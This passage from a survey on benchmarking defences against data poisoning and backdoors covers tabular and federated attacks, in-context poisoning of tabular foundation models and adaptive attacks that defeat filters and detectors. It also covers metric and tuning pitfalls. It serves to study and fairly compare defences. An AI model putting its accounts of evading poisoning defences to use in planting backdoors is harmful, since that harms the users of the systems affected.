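Here $c$ is the category's count and $c_{\max}$ is the count of the most common category in that column. The most common category becomes 0, and one that occurs only once becomes 1. The attacker can then use gradients to find a single change that works for every row, round the results to the nearest real categories and convert them back. Every cell gets a legal value, but the attacker never checks that the columns are consistent with each other. Forest Cover Type stores soil type in 40 yes/no columns, so a triggered row could have two soil types or none.

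The table shows the ASR (%) at a 2% poison ratio for some of the tests on the two datasets where the attacks differed most.

| Dataset and model | BadNets | Tabdoor, in-bounds | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, FT-Transformer | 87 | 15 | 100 |
| Census income, TabNet | 53 | 2 | 97 |
| Census income, XGBoost | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Bank marketing, TabNet | 73 | 24 | 88 |
| Bank marketing, XGBoost | 100 | 99 | 97 |

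CatBack beat both rivals on all three neural networks for these datasets. On XGBoost, BadNets matched or slightly beat CatBack on all five datasets in the study. The other three datasets are nearly useless for ranking the attacks, because every attack succeeded more than 93% of the time.

The comparison held the poison ratio constant but not the number of columns each attack could change. Tajalli and colleagues adapted BadNets from images to tables by changing the same share of the input as the image patch covers, about 8%, which is one of the census table's 12 columns. Tabdoor changed three columns, and CatBack could change all 12.

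### Why the defence results conflict

The Tabdoor and CatBack papers share three authors but report opposite results for fine-pruning on the same model and dataset, FT-Transformer on Forest Cover Type. Tabdoor reports that fine-pruning cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. CatBack reports an attack success rate of 98.7% after fine-pruning, with accuracy at 79%.

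The two studies used different triggers and different settings. Pleiter and colleagues pruned neurons until the backdoor was gone, which a real defender could not check, and then retrained the model on 20,000 clean rows until it converged. Tajalli and colleagues pruned 90% of the neurons in the chosen layers and retrained for five passes through the data. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the difference is due to the attack.

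Spectral signatures, which filters out outlying examples, did best of the three defences Pleiter and colleagues tried, but it mostly failed once they changed the trigger to the most common values within the target class. Against CatBack, it failed in more than 75% of cases, even though it was given the true poison ratio.

Neural Cleanse seemed to fail completely against CatBack, but most of that test could not have succeeded. After reconstructing a trigger for each class, the method checks whether any trigger's size $s$ is unusual:

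$$\text{score}=\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The MAD is the median distance from the median, and a score above 2 counts as a detection. With only two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so that distance is also the MAD and the score is always $1/1.4826\approx0.67$. Four of the five datasets have two classes, and 11 of the 12 backdoored models trained on them scored between 0.66 and 0.68. Only the three models for Forest Cover Type, which has seven classes, can show whether the method works, and none of them scored above 2. Pleiter and colleagues had already noted that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes.

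Beatrix, another detector in the study, standardises its scores in a similar way. Its score was the logarithm of the same constant, −0.394, for 11 of the same 12 models.

Neither paper reports a test of a model-based defence on XGBoost, although both planted backdoors in it.

### Flipped labels

Studies disagree about which models best withstand random label flipping. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped 20% of the labels and found that a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy. On one dataset, logistic regression lost seven points and a linear support vector machine (SVM) lost five. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) instead reports that the random forest was less robust than the SVM.

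Khan and Abusaqer's study has a general title, but its datasets are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. It flattens each image into 784 columns that all have the same range, and uses no real tables. It uses a single fixed seed and tests no defences, leaving them and class imbalance to future work. It therefore cannot help anyone choose a defence for tabular data.

Logistic regression withstood one targeted attack better than a random forest did, the reverse of their order under random flipping. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) took a row that a model classified correctly and added an exact copy with the wrong label to the labelled rows. The prediction almost always flipped for the random forest and hardly ever for logistic regression.

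The study mainly examines tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained mostly on synthetic tables. They take a set of labelled rows as input along with the row to classify, and need no further training. Across 30 numerical tables, one mislabelled copy flipped 53% of correct predictions by TabICL and 65% by TabPFN, two such models, even though they were given up to 2,400 labelled rows. Performance on other rows hardly changed.

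Alparslan also ran each test with the correct label on the copy, which flipped almost nothing. This control separates the effect of the false label from that of the duplicate, and few poisoning studies include one. The attack would be easy to stop, because a search for duplicates would find the copy.

Some label defences rely on clean data that the defender could train on instead. *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (2024) describes a method that corrects suspect labels using each sample's nearest neighbours. The best number of neighbours was 33 for one dataset and 5 for another. The researchers chose those numbers using the original, unpoisoned data, which also supplied the neighbours.

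### Network traffic and what an attacker can really change

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested poisoning on two intrusion-detection tables, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, which covers traffic from internet-connected devices. Much of their work was cleaning the data. About 41% of N-BaIoT's rows were exact duplicates, so a random split would have put many of the same rows in both the training and test data. One of its 115 columns was enough to classify 98.9% of a sample correctly. The researchers removed the duplicates and that column, along with seven similar columns from CIC-IDS2017. Without these steps, a defence could score well by memorising rows or relying on one giveaway column.

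TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL received 2,000 labelled rows for each of five seeds. Poisoning ten of those rows was enough to plant a backdoor with an average attack success rate of at least 95% on both tables. The trigger was extreme, setting the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their mean, and the researchers did not check whether real traffic could contain such values.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model received. The attacker favoured rows that closely resembled the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically, even when these rows made up 20% of the total. They note that other ways of choosing rows might work better, but the contrast suggests that much of the backdoor's effect came from the attacker's ability to write impossible values and false labels.

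The attack success rate for XGBoost was 0% throughout, but only because the researchers trained it on clean data as a control. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 2% of XGBoost's training data, their attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

### Scores for rare classes

Suppose 200 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent. One model flags nothing. Another catches 160 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

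| Score | Flags nothing | Catches 160 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all payments classified correctly | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Recall: share of frauds flagged | 0% | 80% |
| Precision: share of flagged payments that are frauds | undefined | 14% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the recall for each class | 50% | 89.5% |

The useless model scores highest on accuracy. Alparslan uses another common score, the AUC, which is the chance that a random fraud gets a higher risk score than a random legitimate payment. The AUC does not depend on how rare fraud is, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. Precision and recall at a stated threshold are therefore also worth reporting.

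This problem affects published results. In the credit-card table, a model that classified every payment as legitimate would have an accuracy of about 99.8%, and its ASR would be 100% if "legitimate" were also the attacker's target class. One of Tajalli and colleagues' backdoored models has almost exactly these scores, 99.83% and 100.0%. The two scores don't show whether the model contains a working backdoor or has just stopped detecting fraud, but its recall on clean frauds would.

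Evaluating filters requires the same care, because poisoned rows are also a rare class. Isolation Forest, a popular outlier detector, found none of CatBack's 520 poisoned rows in the census data, yet it classified 96% of all rows correctly.

The ASR also needs a baseline from a clean model. On HIGGS, a table of particle-physics measurements, Pleiter and colleagues found that their in-bounds trigger made a clean model choose the target class in most cases. A high ASR there is weak evidence that the poisoning worked, and a defence could not lower it by removing the poison.

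Class imbalance also complicates the attacker's budget. When Pleiter and colleagues poisoned 1% of a rare class in Forest Cover Type, they changed about 60 rows, or 0.016% of the training data. In Alparslan's sample of the credit-card table, each model trained on only four frauds, so five false ones would have outnumbered the real ones. A comparison should state the number of poisoned rows and their share of each class, as well as the overall ratio.

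### What a tabular comparison has to fix

No accepted common benchmark for poisoning defences on tables seems to exist as of December 2026. *TabAttackBench* (2025) covers 11 tabular datasets, but its attacks change inputs at test time and leave the training data alone. The same is true of TabularBench, an earlier benchmark, although it does require attacks to respect realistic constraints on the columns. A poisoning benchmark could borrow that idea by defining the edits an attacker may make to a row $x$:

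$$F(x)=\{x' : x'_j=x_j \text{ for } j\notin M,\quad x'_j\in V_j \text{ for } j\in M,\quad g_k(x')\le 0 \text{ for all } k\}$$

$M$ is the set of columns the attacker can change, $V_j$ contains the permitted values of column $j$, and each $g_k$ expresses a relation between columns, for example that a minimum cannot exceed a mean. A backdoor needs two such sets, one for training rows and one for new inputs. A corrupt clerk may be able to rewrite any column of old loan records, but a borrower who wants to activate the backdoor can set only a few columns of a new application.

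Categories have to be encoded the same way for every defence. On the bank-marketing data, switching from one-hot columns to numbered categories raised FT-Transformer's clean accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0%, a bigger difference than many defences make. Encoding also changes which rows count as outliers. One-hot columns put all categories equally far apart, but numbering the categories puts category 1 much closer to category 2 than to category 9, even if the order is arbitrary.

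Each defence also needs testing on at least one tree ensemble and one neural network, with separate results for each model. An average would hide reversals like the one between BadNets and CatBack. It would also leave unclear how to score defences such as fine-pruning, which cannot run on trees.

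## Which attacks must a defence face, and how strong must they be?

A list of permitted edits, like the one proposed above for tables, limits what an attacker may change, but attacks within those limits can still vary in strength. A defence that stops a weak attack may do nothing against a strong one, so a comparison also needs a rule for choosing the attacks.

Much of the careful thinking about which attacks to test against, and at what strength, comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at test time to fool a trained model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects that field's advice, and was written after a series of published defences had quickly failed. Most of the advice also applies to poisoning, though some of it needs changing.

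### Attacks inside the stated threat model

As a general rule, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence under the threat model its designers state. If the designers claim that it withstands attackers who control up to 20% of the clients, defeating it with 40% shows something useful about its limits but does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues also want the threat model to be precise, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim.

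However, designers must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. A federated server's random choice of clients in each round would probably qualify, but the name of its aggregation rule would not.

A defence can look much better than it is if it is tested only against attacks with one goal. FLAME, a federated defence against backdoors, shortens overly long updates and discards those that point in unusual directions. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that an older untargeted attack failed completely against FLAME and two other recent defences, MDAM and FLDetector, but that their own backdoor attacks succeeded against all three.

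Every defence in a comparison must face the same attacks, so those attacks must fall within every defence's threat model. Yang and colleagues showed that all four defences can fail, but they switched to untargeted attacks for centred clipping, which limits the length of each update, so their results can't show which defence is best. If the threat models of two defences don't overlap, reporting them in separate tables is more honest than ranking them together.

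### A minimal panel

Four kinds of run cover the main ways in which a defence can disappoint.

The easiest test to run is one with no attack. When Abad and colleagues applied defences to unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, average accuracy ranged from 82.4% with BadExpert to 3.6% with AIBD. AIBD's default settings may explain its low accuracy, but without the attack-free run a reader might blame the attack. Most of the defence papers they reviewed do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

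The next attack to include is a simple one, such as random label flipping or BadNets. A defence that handles hard attacks does not always handle easy ones. For example, compatibility clustering, a filter that acts before training, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. In FLPoison, simple attacks even score highest on average. Using them is a problem only when researchers test nothing harder. According to Khan and colleagues, roughly 40% of federated defence papers make this mistake, relying on simplistic attacks.

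The panel also needs a strong published attack, ideally a recent one that works differently from the simple one. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one full of near-duplicates. Whoever runs the comparison should first try each attack on an undefended model, since errors in attack code can lower success rates just as a working defence does.

The standard for a strong attack changes quickly. The five attacks that Abad and colleagues found most often in defence papers all date from 2021 or earlier. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes PoisonedFL, an untargeted attack that requires no knowledge of the defence or the honest clients' data. Its hostile updates push in a consistent direction from round to round, so their effects add up, whereas those of older attacks partly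 cancel. PoisonedFL broke eight federated defences across five datasets. In most cases it did more damage than older attacks, even when the older attackers could see every honest client's model. Any panel of attacks fixed before 2024 would therefore have overstated the robustness of those eight defences.

The last run is an adaptive attack. Building one for each defence takes far more work than any other part of the panel.

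### Why fixed attacks make defences look too good

A static attack stays the same whatever the defence. Designers usually know the standard static attacks while developing a defence, and adjust it until it stops them. A good score against those attacks may therefore overstate how well the defence would work against attacks it wasn't tuned to stop.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured the effect for data filters. They took five filters, each with its own test for a suspicious training example:

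- its distance from the centre of its class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres;
- its loss under a model trained on all the data;
- how much of it lies outside the data's main directions of variation;
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and a linear SVM was then trained on the rest. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones, and knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues ran the same poison against each filter separately and recorded the lowest resulting error, so an attack succeeded only if it beat all five filters.

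| Dataset | Clean training examples | Test error without poison | Test error with 3% poison, best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam emails) | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (images) | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

Older attacks were far less effective against the same filters. The researchers adapted two of them to the filters, but these versions still raised the error on Enron to no more than about 10%. Testing only these two would have shown less than half the damage that the filters allow.

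The new attacks succeeded because the filters flag examples that stand out, and an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each looks ordinary beside the others and all stay within the filters' limits.

The handwritten digits are different because earlier work had proved that the two filters based on class centres, used together, limit the damage any attack can do to that dataset at small budgets. So the low error there can't be explained only by weak attacks. Without such a proof, a low error is evidence only that the defence works against the attacks somebody has tried.

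The study also shows how much the attacker's knowledge can affect a ranking. When the defender trained the classifier with a loss function the attacker didn't expect, or stopped after one pass through the data, the attacks still worked against four of the five filters, but the filter based on loss now reduced the damage considerably. That filter would look like the best of the five in a paper whose attacker had to guess the training procedure, but would stand out much less if the attacker knew it.

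These were linear models, mostly with two classes, and assuming that the attacker sees the test data is generous to the attacker. But the same thing has since happened to regression. TRIM's good results in 2018 were against attacks that aimed only to do damage. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which each poisoned point does less damage but is less likely to be detected, and the attacker adds more points to compensate. It got past the existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. The attacker did not know which defence was in use, so a fully adaptive attack might do more harm.

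### What an adaptive test has to do

Carlini and colleagues ask the designers of a defence to work out what could defeat it and then try that. They consider a test against attackers who don't know the defence to be "of very limited utility". Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences.

By 2020 nearly every new defence against adversarial examples came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all within the threat models their designers had stated. Most of the defences added no robustness. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. The successful attacks were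 simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools, but no single strategy would have worked against all 13. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each defence must be tested with an attack tuned to it by hand.

The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But it does mean that a claim to have tested an adaptive attack is weak evidence on its own. A useful report of an adaptive test explains which part of the defence the attack targeted, what the attacker knew and what else the researchers tried.

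Poisoning research has produced similar results. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studied systems in which clients add noise to protect their privacy, and found that attacks designed around the server's robust aggregation rule consistently outperformed baseline attacks. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive backdoor attacks defeated leading detectors of poisoned examples, while the researchers' own new detector kept its precision above 90% against all of these attacks. But the researchers designed some of the attacks themselves, and an outsider with no stake in the detector might find a better one.

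In a single paper, Xie and colleagues designed a defence to detect PoisonedFL by its unusual consistency, then evaded it with a slightly modified attack that did almost as much damage. Without the modified attack, the paper would have reported a successful defence.

A new attack also needs to be tested without the defence, because a low attack success rate (ASR) can result from either a good defence or a failed attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that one of its adaptive attacks reached an ASR of 99.99% on CIFAR-10 without the defence, so a low ASR for that attack under the defence can't be due to an attack that never worked.

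Two features of poisoning complicate the advice from 2019. The first is the amount of computation an attack can need. An attacker at test time can try thousands of small changes on a finished model, but a poisoner usually has to train a model, or approximate the training, to see what a change does. Even with the small Enron dataset and a linear classifier, one attack in the study by Koh and colleagues took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, while another took 27 seconds. An adaptive attack on a large network may fail only because the researchers ran out of computing time.

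Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack succeeds more often as its budget grows, and suspect a flaw in the attack if it doesn't. But BackdoorBench found that a larger poison ratio can make a backdoor attack less effective, even when the attack isn't flawed. An attacker who may poison 10% of the data can also choose to poison only 5%. So if designers claim that a defence withstands "up to 10%", its score should come from the most damaging ratio at or below 10%.

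### Are adaptive scores comparable?

Rebuilding an attack for every defence is hard to reconcile with the rule that all defences face the same attacks. If a researcher spends a month trying to break defence A and an afternoon trying to break defence B, B may come out ahead because less effort went into breaking it.

Yang and colleagues tailored attacks to FLAME and MDAM but used only a general attack on FLDetector, because it relies on information from past rounds that is hard to build into an attack. The general attack succeeded, but if it had failed, FLDetector would have looked stronger partly because it was harder to tailor an attack to. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same attack on every defence, reasoning that the defences differ too much in their assumptions.

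The best reply is to report the results of the fixed panel and the adaptive attack separately. The panel gives every defence the same test, so it can support a ranking. The adaptive result applies to only one defence, and the report should state who built the attack, what the attacker knew and how much effort it took. A successful adaptive attack proves that the defence has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that this attempt failed. A defence that ranks first on the panel but fails against its adaptive attack keeps its rank, but nobody should rely on it against a determined attacker.

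Some attackers will just run published code, and a panel measures which defence copes better with them. Carlini and colleagues would presumably still say that the panel is hardly worth having, and they are probably right if the aim is to decide whether a defence is secure.

There are also compromises between fixed and adaptive attacks. Koh and colleagues aimed one attack at all five filters at once, so each filter faced the same test from an attacker who knew about it. Researchers could also run each adaptive attack against every other defence in the comparison whose threat model covers it. An attack built for defence A then becomes another fixed attack for defence B, and the panel of attacks grows stronger as researchers break more defences.

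### Average or worst case

Once the panel is complete, someone has to summarise it. Let $R(d,a)$ be the accuracy that defence $d$ preserves under attack $a$, and $P$ the set of attacks in the panel. The two usual summaries are

$$R_{\text{avg}}(d)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a\in P}R(d,a),\qquad R_{\text{worst}}(d)=\min_{a\in P}R(d,a).$$

They can lead to different conclusions about which defence is better. The invented numbers below show clean accuracy, in percent, under four untargeted attacks with the same budget.

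| Invented example | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92 | 91 | 84 |
| Attack 1 | 81 | 90 | 80 |
| Attack 2 | 70 | 89 | 79 |
| Attack 3 | 55 | 88 | 78 |
| Attack 4 | 30 | 61 | 75 |
| **Average over the four attacks** | 59 | **82** | 78 |
| **Worst of the four attacks** | 30 | 61 | **75** |

A wins on average, by four points, and B wins on the worst attack, by 14.

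The average measures how well a defence will do if attacks arrive in the same mix as in the panel, which here means that each attack is equally likely, whatever the defence. The worst case measures how well it will do if the attacker can pick whichever of these four attacks hurts it most. An attacker who knows the defence and can test attacks on it beforehand can do this. A is the sensible choice for a defender who expects mostly crude attacks. In this example, A stays ahead until attack 4 makes up about 42% of all attacks, assuming that the other three remain equally common.

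The average also depends on which other attacks are on the list. If the benchmark's designers add two close variants of attack 4, with the same results, A's average falls to 75 and B's only to 77, so the order reverses although the variants add no new information. If they add two variants of attack 1 instead, A's lead grows from four points to six. Neither change affects the worst case. However, a single attack decides the worst case, so one unlucky run or one attack outside the threat model can ruin a defence's score.

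For backdoors, the worst case is the highest ASR, reported alongside clean accuracy. Clean accuracy shouldn't be averaged across backdoor and untargeted attacks, because the backdoors would raise every defence's score.

Carlini and colleagues go further and recommend evaluating each test input against whichever attack works best on it. This suits test-time attacks, because an attacker can try several on one image and keep whichever works. But a poisoner must choose one poisoned dataset before training, and the resulting model classifies every input. The worst case for untargeted and backdoor attacks is therefore the run with the worst overall result. Targeted poisoning is an exception, because the attacker can choose a different method for each target.

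Research on test-time attacks suggests that it matters a great deal whether results are summarised by the average or the worst case. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark of defences against many kinds of attack, found that defences had improved on average, but that every one did worse than random guessing in the worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models against several types of small change to the input. Compared with the single type that evaluations usually report, robustness was 12.3 points lower on average across the types and 23.5 points lower for the worst type. The gap of about 11 points between the two summaries is larger than many of the improvements that defence papers report.

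## How should hyperparameters be fixed, and what may a defence be told?

Defences have their own settings, which somebody has to choose before testing any attack. A filter needs a threshold for suspicion, a pruning method needs the number of neurons to cut, and Krum needs the number of attackers. The studies discussed so far range from keeping every default (Abad and colleagues) to pruning until the backdoor was gone (Pleiter and colleagues).

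### Four rules for choosing settings

| Rule | What it measures | Which defences it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper's defaults | What a user gets by downloading the code and running it | Those whose designers tuned them on similar data |
| One setting for all datasets | How well a setting carries over to new data | Those with few settings, or settings that don't depend on the data's scale |
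| An equal tuning budget | What each method achieves for the same effort | Those that are easy to tune |
| Tuning with knowledge of the attack | The best the method could possibly do | Those with many sensitive settings |

Default hyperparameters need no further tuning, and they leave whoever runs the comparison little room to favour one method. But they come from somebody else's tuning, often on CIFAR-10, and can fail badly on other data, as Meta-Sift's probably did on CIFAR-100.

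Using one setting everywhere stops researchers from tuning a defence to each dataset. Ideally, that setting should be chosen on a dataset outside the comparison. A rule such as "remove the most suspicious 5%" transfers to new models and datasets more easily than a distance threshold, because distances change with the model and the data.

Giving every defence the same number of tuning trials can favour those with fewer settings. Suppose a simple defence has one setting and works whenever that setting falls in the right third of its range, while a complicated defence has three such settings that must all be right. After 20 random trials, the simple defence has almost certainly found a working configuration, while the complicated one has done so with probability $1-(26/27)^{20}\approx 53\%$. This is arguably a fair penalty, since a real user would face the same difficulty. Trials also differ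 in computing time, so a budget in computing hours can give a different ranking from a budget in trials.

The undefended baseline needs tuning too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed this in a related field, where models train on several kinds of data and must predict well on a new kind. They gave nine methods 20 random trials each. With a modern network, data augmentation and careful tuning, the simplest method, which just minimises average training error, matched or beat the published results of more specialised methods. No other method beat it by more than one point on average under the same selection rule.

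### The search range can decide the winner

A tuning budget also needs a range of values to search. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that this range can change the result of a comparison. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, including SGD and Adam. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD outperformed Adam. When they also tuned $\epsilon$, a small constant in Adam's update formula, the two performed about equally well.

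Both hyperparameter searches look reasonable, but one supports the claim that SGD beats Adam and the other contradicts it. Statistical tests don't solve this, because error bars describe the variation within one search, not what a different search would have found. Cooper and colleagues prove that a modified random search can avoid supporting contradictory conclusions within a given computing budget. This guarantees only consistency, so the conclusion could still be wrong.

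The same thing can easily happen with poisoning defences. If 10% of the training data is poisoned and the search lets a filter remove at most 5%, at least half the poison will remain however many trials the search runs. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that develops the 2021 work, recommends that researchers state how they chose the search range. Configuration files like FLPoison's help others repeat a run, but a file of final values doesn't show why the researchers chose them.

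### Picking a threshold by looking at attack success

Researchers often tune a defence with knowledge of the attack without describing it that way. In an invented example, a filter can remove 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, 92% or 89% and an ASR of 70%, 15% or 4%. A researcher who sees both scores picks 10% and reports an ASR of 15%. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the ASR. They can only compare accuracy, so they would remove 5% and leave the ASR at 70%.

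*Training with More Confidence* (2022) contains a clear example of this leak. It set its defence's selection threshold at 10% because the ASR of one version of BadNets rose significantly at higher thresholds. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) found that the best pruning threshold differed between attacks, and recommended a value between 3 and 4 because it worked well across those tested. A threshold chosen this way may be good, but testing it against the same attacks overstates the defence's performance.

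Sensitivity tests are a partial answer. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports that one fixed threshold on CIFAR-10 kept the ASR below 20% for every attack tested and lowered accuracy by at most five points. So the leak can't have helped much there, unless the attacks tested shared a trait that a new attack would lack. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) also describes its defence as not overly sensitive. The ASR rose only from 0.31% to 2.70% as one threshold went from 0.5 to 0.7, but this test used only BadNets at a 5% poison ratio.

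A defender can avoid the leak by setting the threshold on harmless data. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which detects backdoor triggers in prompts to language models, scored about 100 harmless prompts and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. On other data, the detector then caught 99–100% of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5–8% of the harmless ones. The target was 5%, but an error of two or three points is unsurprising with so few prompts. A comparison could set every detector's threshold this way, giving them all about the same false-alarm rate and making their detection rates directly comparable.

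### What a defender can select on

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its hyperparameters. They compared three procedures, each using different data to pick the best of the 20 trials. The table shows accuracy in percent for the plain method and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a specialised alternative. In Colored MNIST, a set of digits, the relation between colour and label changes from one kind of data to the next.

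| Data used for selection | Plain method, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Plain method, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples of the training kinds | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training kind left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Examples of the test kind ("oracle") | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM matches the plain method under ordinary selection and beats it by almost 12 points under oracle selection, which requires access to the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, but they allow it as a diagnostic if researchers label it clearly and limit access to the test data. They allowed 20 test evaluations per method, one for the final model from each trial.

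A defender may have validation data that is clean, validation data that may be poisoned, or none. Clean data works well for tuning against untargeted attacks, but it can mislead for backdoors. Most defences reduce clean accuracy a little, so the setting with the highest accuracy tends to be the one that defends least. It would be better to fix an acceptable loss of clean accuracy in advance, say two percentage points, and use the strongest setting that stays within it.

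Validation data from the same source as the training data may contain the same poison. Triggered examples then carry the attacker's label in both sets, so a model with a working backdoor scores slightly higher than one without. If there is no validation data, the defender has to rely on fixed values or on signals from training, such as the loss levelling off, which iTrim looks for. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) uses a setting that depends on the strength of the attack, so when the attack is unknown, it combines models with different values of that setting instead of picking one.

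Just as they can leave out each kind of data in turn, researchers could tune every defence on some attacks and score it on an attack they had left out. A real defender could do much the same by planting backdoors in a copy of the data, since anyone can measure the ASR of a trigger they chose themselves. The result depends on how closely the practice attacks resemble the real one, but the procedure uses only information a defender could have.

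Data used only to choose hyperparameters still counts as data the method needs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) makes this point about methods said not to need subgroup labels. If researchers use those labels to choose the settings, the methods have had oracle help. A poisoning defence said to need no clean data has had the same kind of help if its threshold was chosen on a clean validation set.

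### Settings learned again under attack

The choice of settings can also make a method look worse than it is. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied regularisation, a standard part of training that penalises large parameters. With the common $L_2$ penalty, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}},w)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

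where $w$ are the model's parameters and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty makes it harder for a few poisoned examples to move the model far. Earlier work had found regularised classifiers very vulnerable to poisoning, but had kept $\lambda$ constant however much poison there was.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the defender choose $\lambda$ again after each attack, using a small trusted validation set. The attacker knows this and designs the poison $\mathcal{D}_p$ accordingly:

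$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}},w^\star),$$

where $w^\star$ is the model trained on the poisoned data with that $\lambda$. They tested logistic regression and small neural networks on three two-class image tasks, such as telling handwritten 0s from 8s. Each task had 5,000 training images, up to 35% of them poisoned, and 500 or 1,000 trusted images. They averaged ten random splits of the data.

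The test error rose sharply under attack with no regularisation and, for logistic regression, also with the $\lambda$ that had worked best on clean data. A very large $\lambda$ kept the error fairly stable, but the model did worse without an attack. Learning $\lambda$ again gave good accuracy without an attack and only a moderate rise in error with one. The learned $\lambda$ grew with the amount of poison before levelling off.

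An earlier paper, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), gives some idea of the size of the effect for a neural network learning to tell dogs from fish. With weak, fixed regularisation, the network's test error reached 12% when 16.6% of the data was poisoned. When $\lambda$ was learned again, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the data was poisoned.

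The researchers conclude that fixed hyperparameters give an "overly pessimistic" view of robustness. This seems right for regularisation, but two things may exaggerate the difference. The attacker's problem is harder when $\lambda$ is adjusted in response to the attack, and the method used to solve it may find only a local optimum, so part of the improvement could come from a weaker attack. The defender also gains 500 or more trusted images, which might be enough on their own to train a model that separates 0s from 8s quite well.

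A larger trusted validation set didn't always help the defender. When the defender relearned $\lambda$, a smaller set gave a lower error on the digit and clothing tasks but a higher error on the colour photograph task. The attacker in this worst case can also see the validation set, and a larger one helps them design poison that works on new data.

A comparison of defences should therefore use the same procedure to select $\lambda$ and similar training settings in every run, including the undefended one. If only the defended models are retuned after the attack, any gain from retuning will look like an effect of the defence.

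### Knowledge as a resource

Information about the attack can help a defence as much as extra data or computing time. In federated learning, the clearest example is the number of attackers. The trimmed mean, a common aggregation rule, sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest, and averages the rest. Here $\hat f$ is the server's estimate of the true number of attackers, $f$. Suppose eight honest clients send +1 and two attackers send −20. With $\hat f=2$ the result is +1, but with $\hat f=1$ one attacker's value remains and the result is about −1.6.

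Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed both kinds of error. ("Byzantine" clients can send anything at all.) They prove that underestimating $f$ can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Overestimating it is safer but has a cost. They measure a rule by the smallest $\kappa$ for which its squared error is always at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. For any rule built to tolerate $\hat f\ge f$ attackers among $n$ clients,

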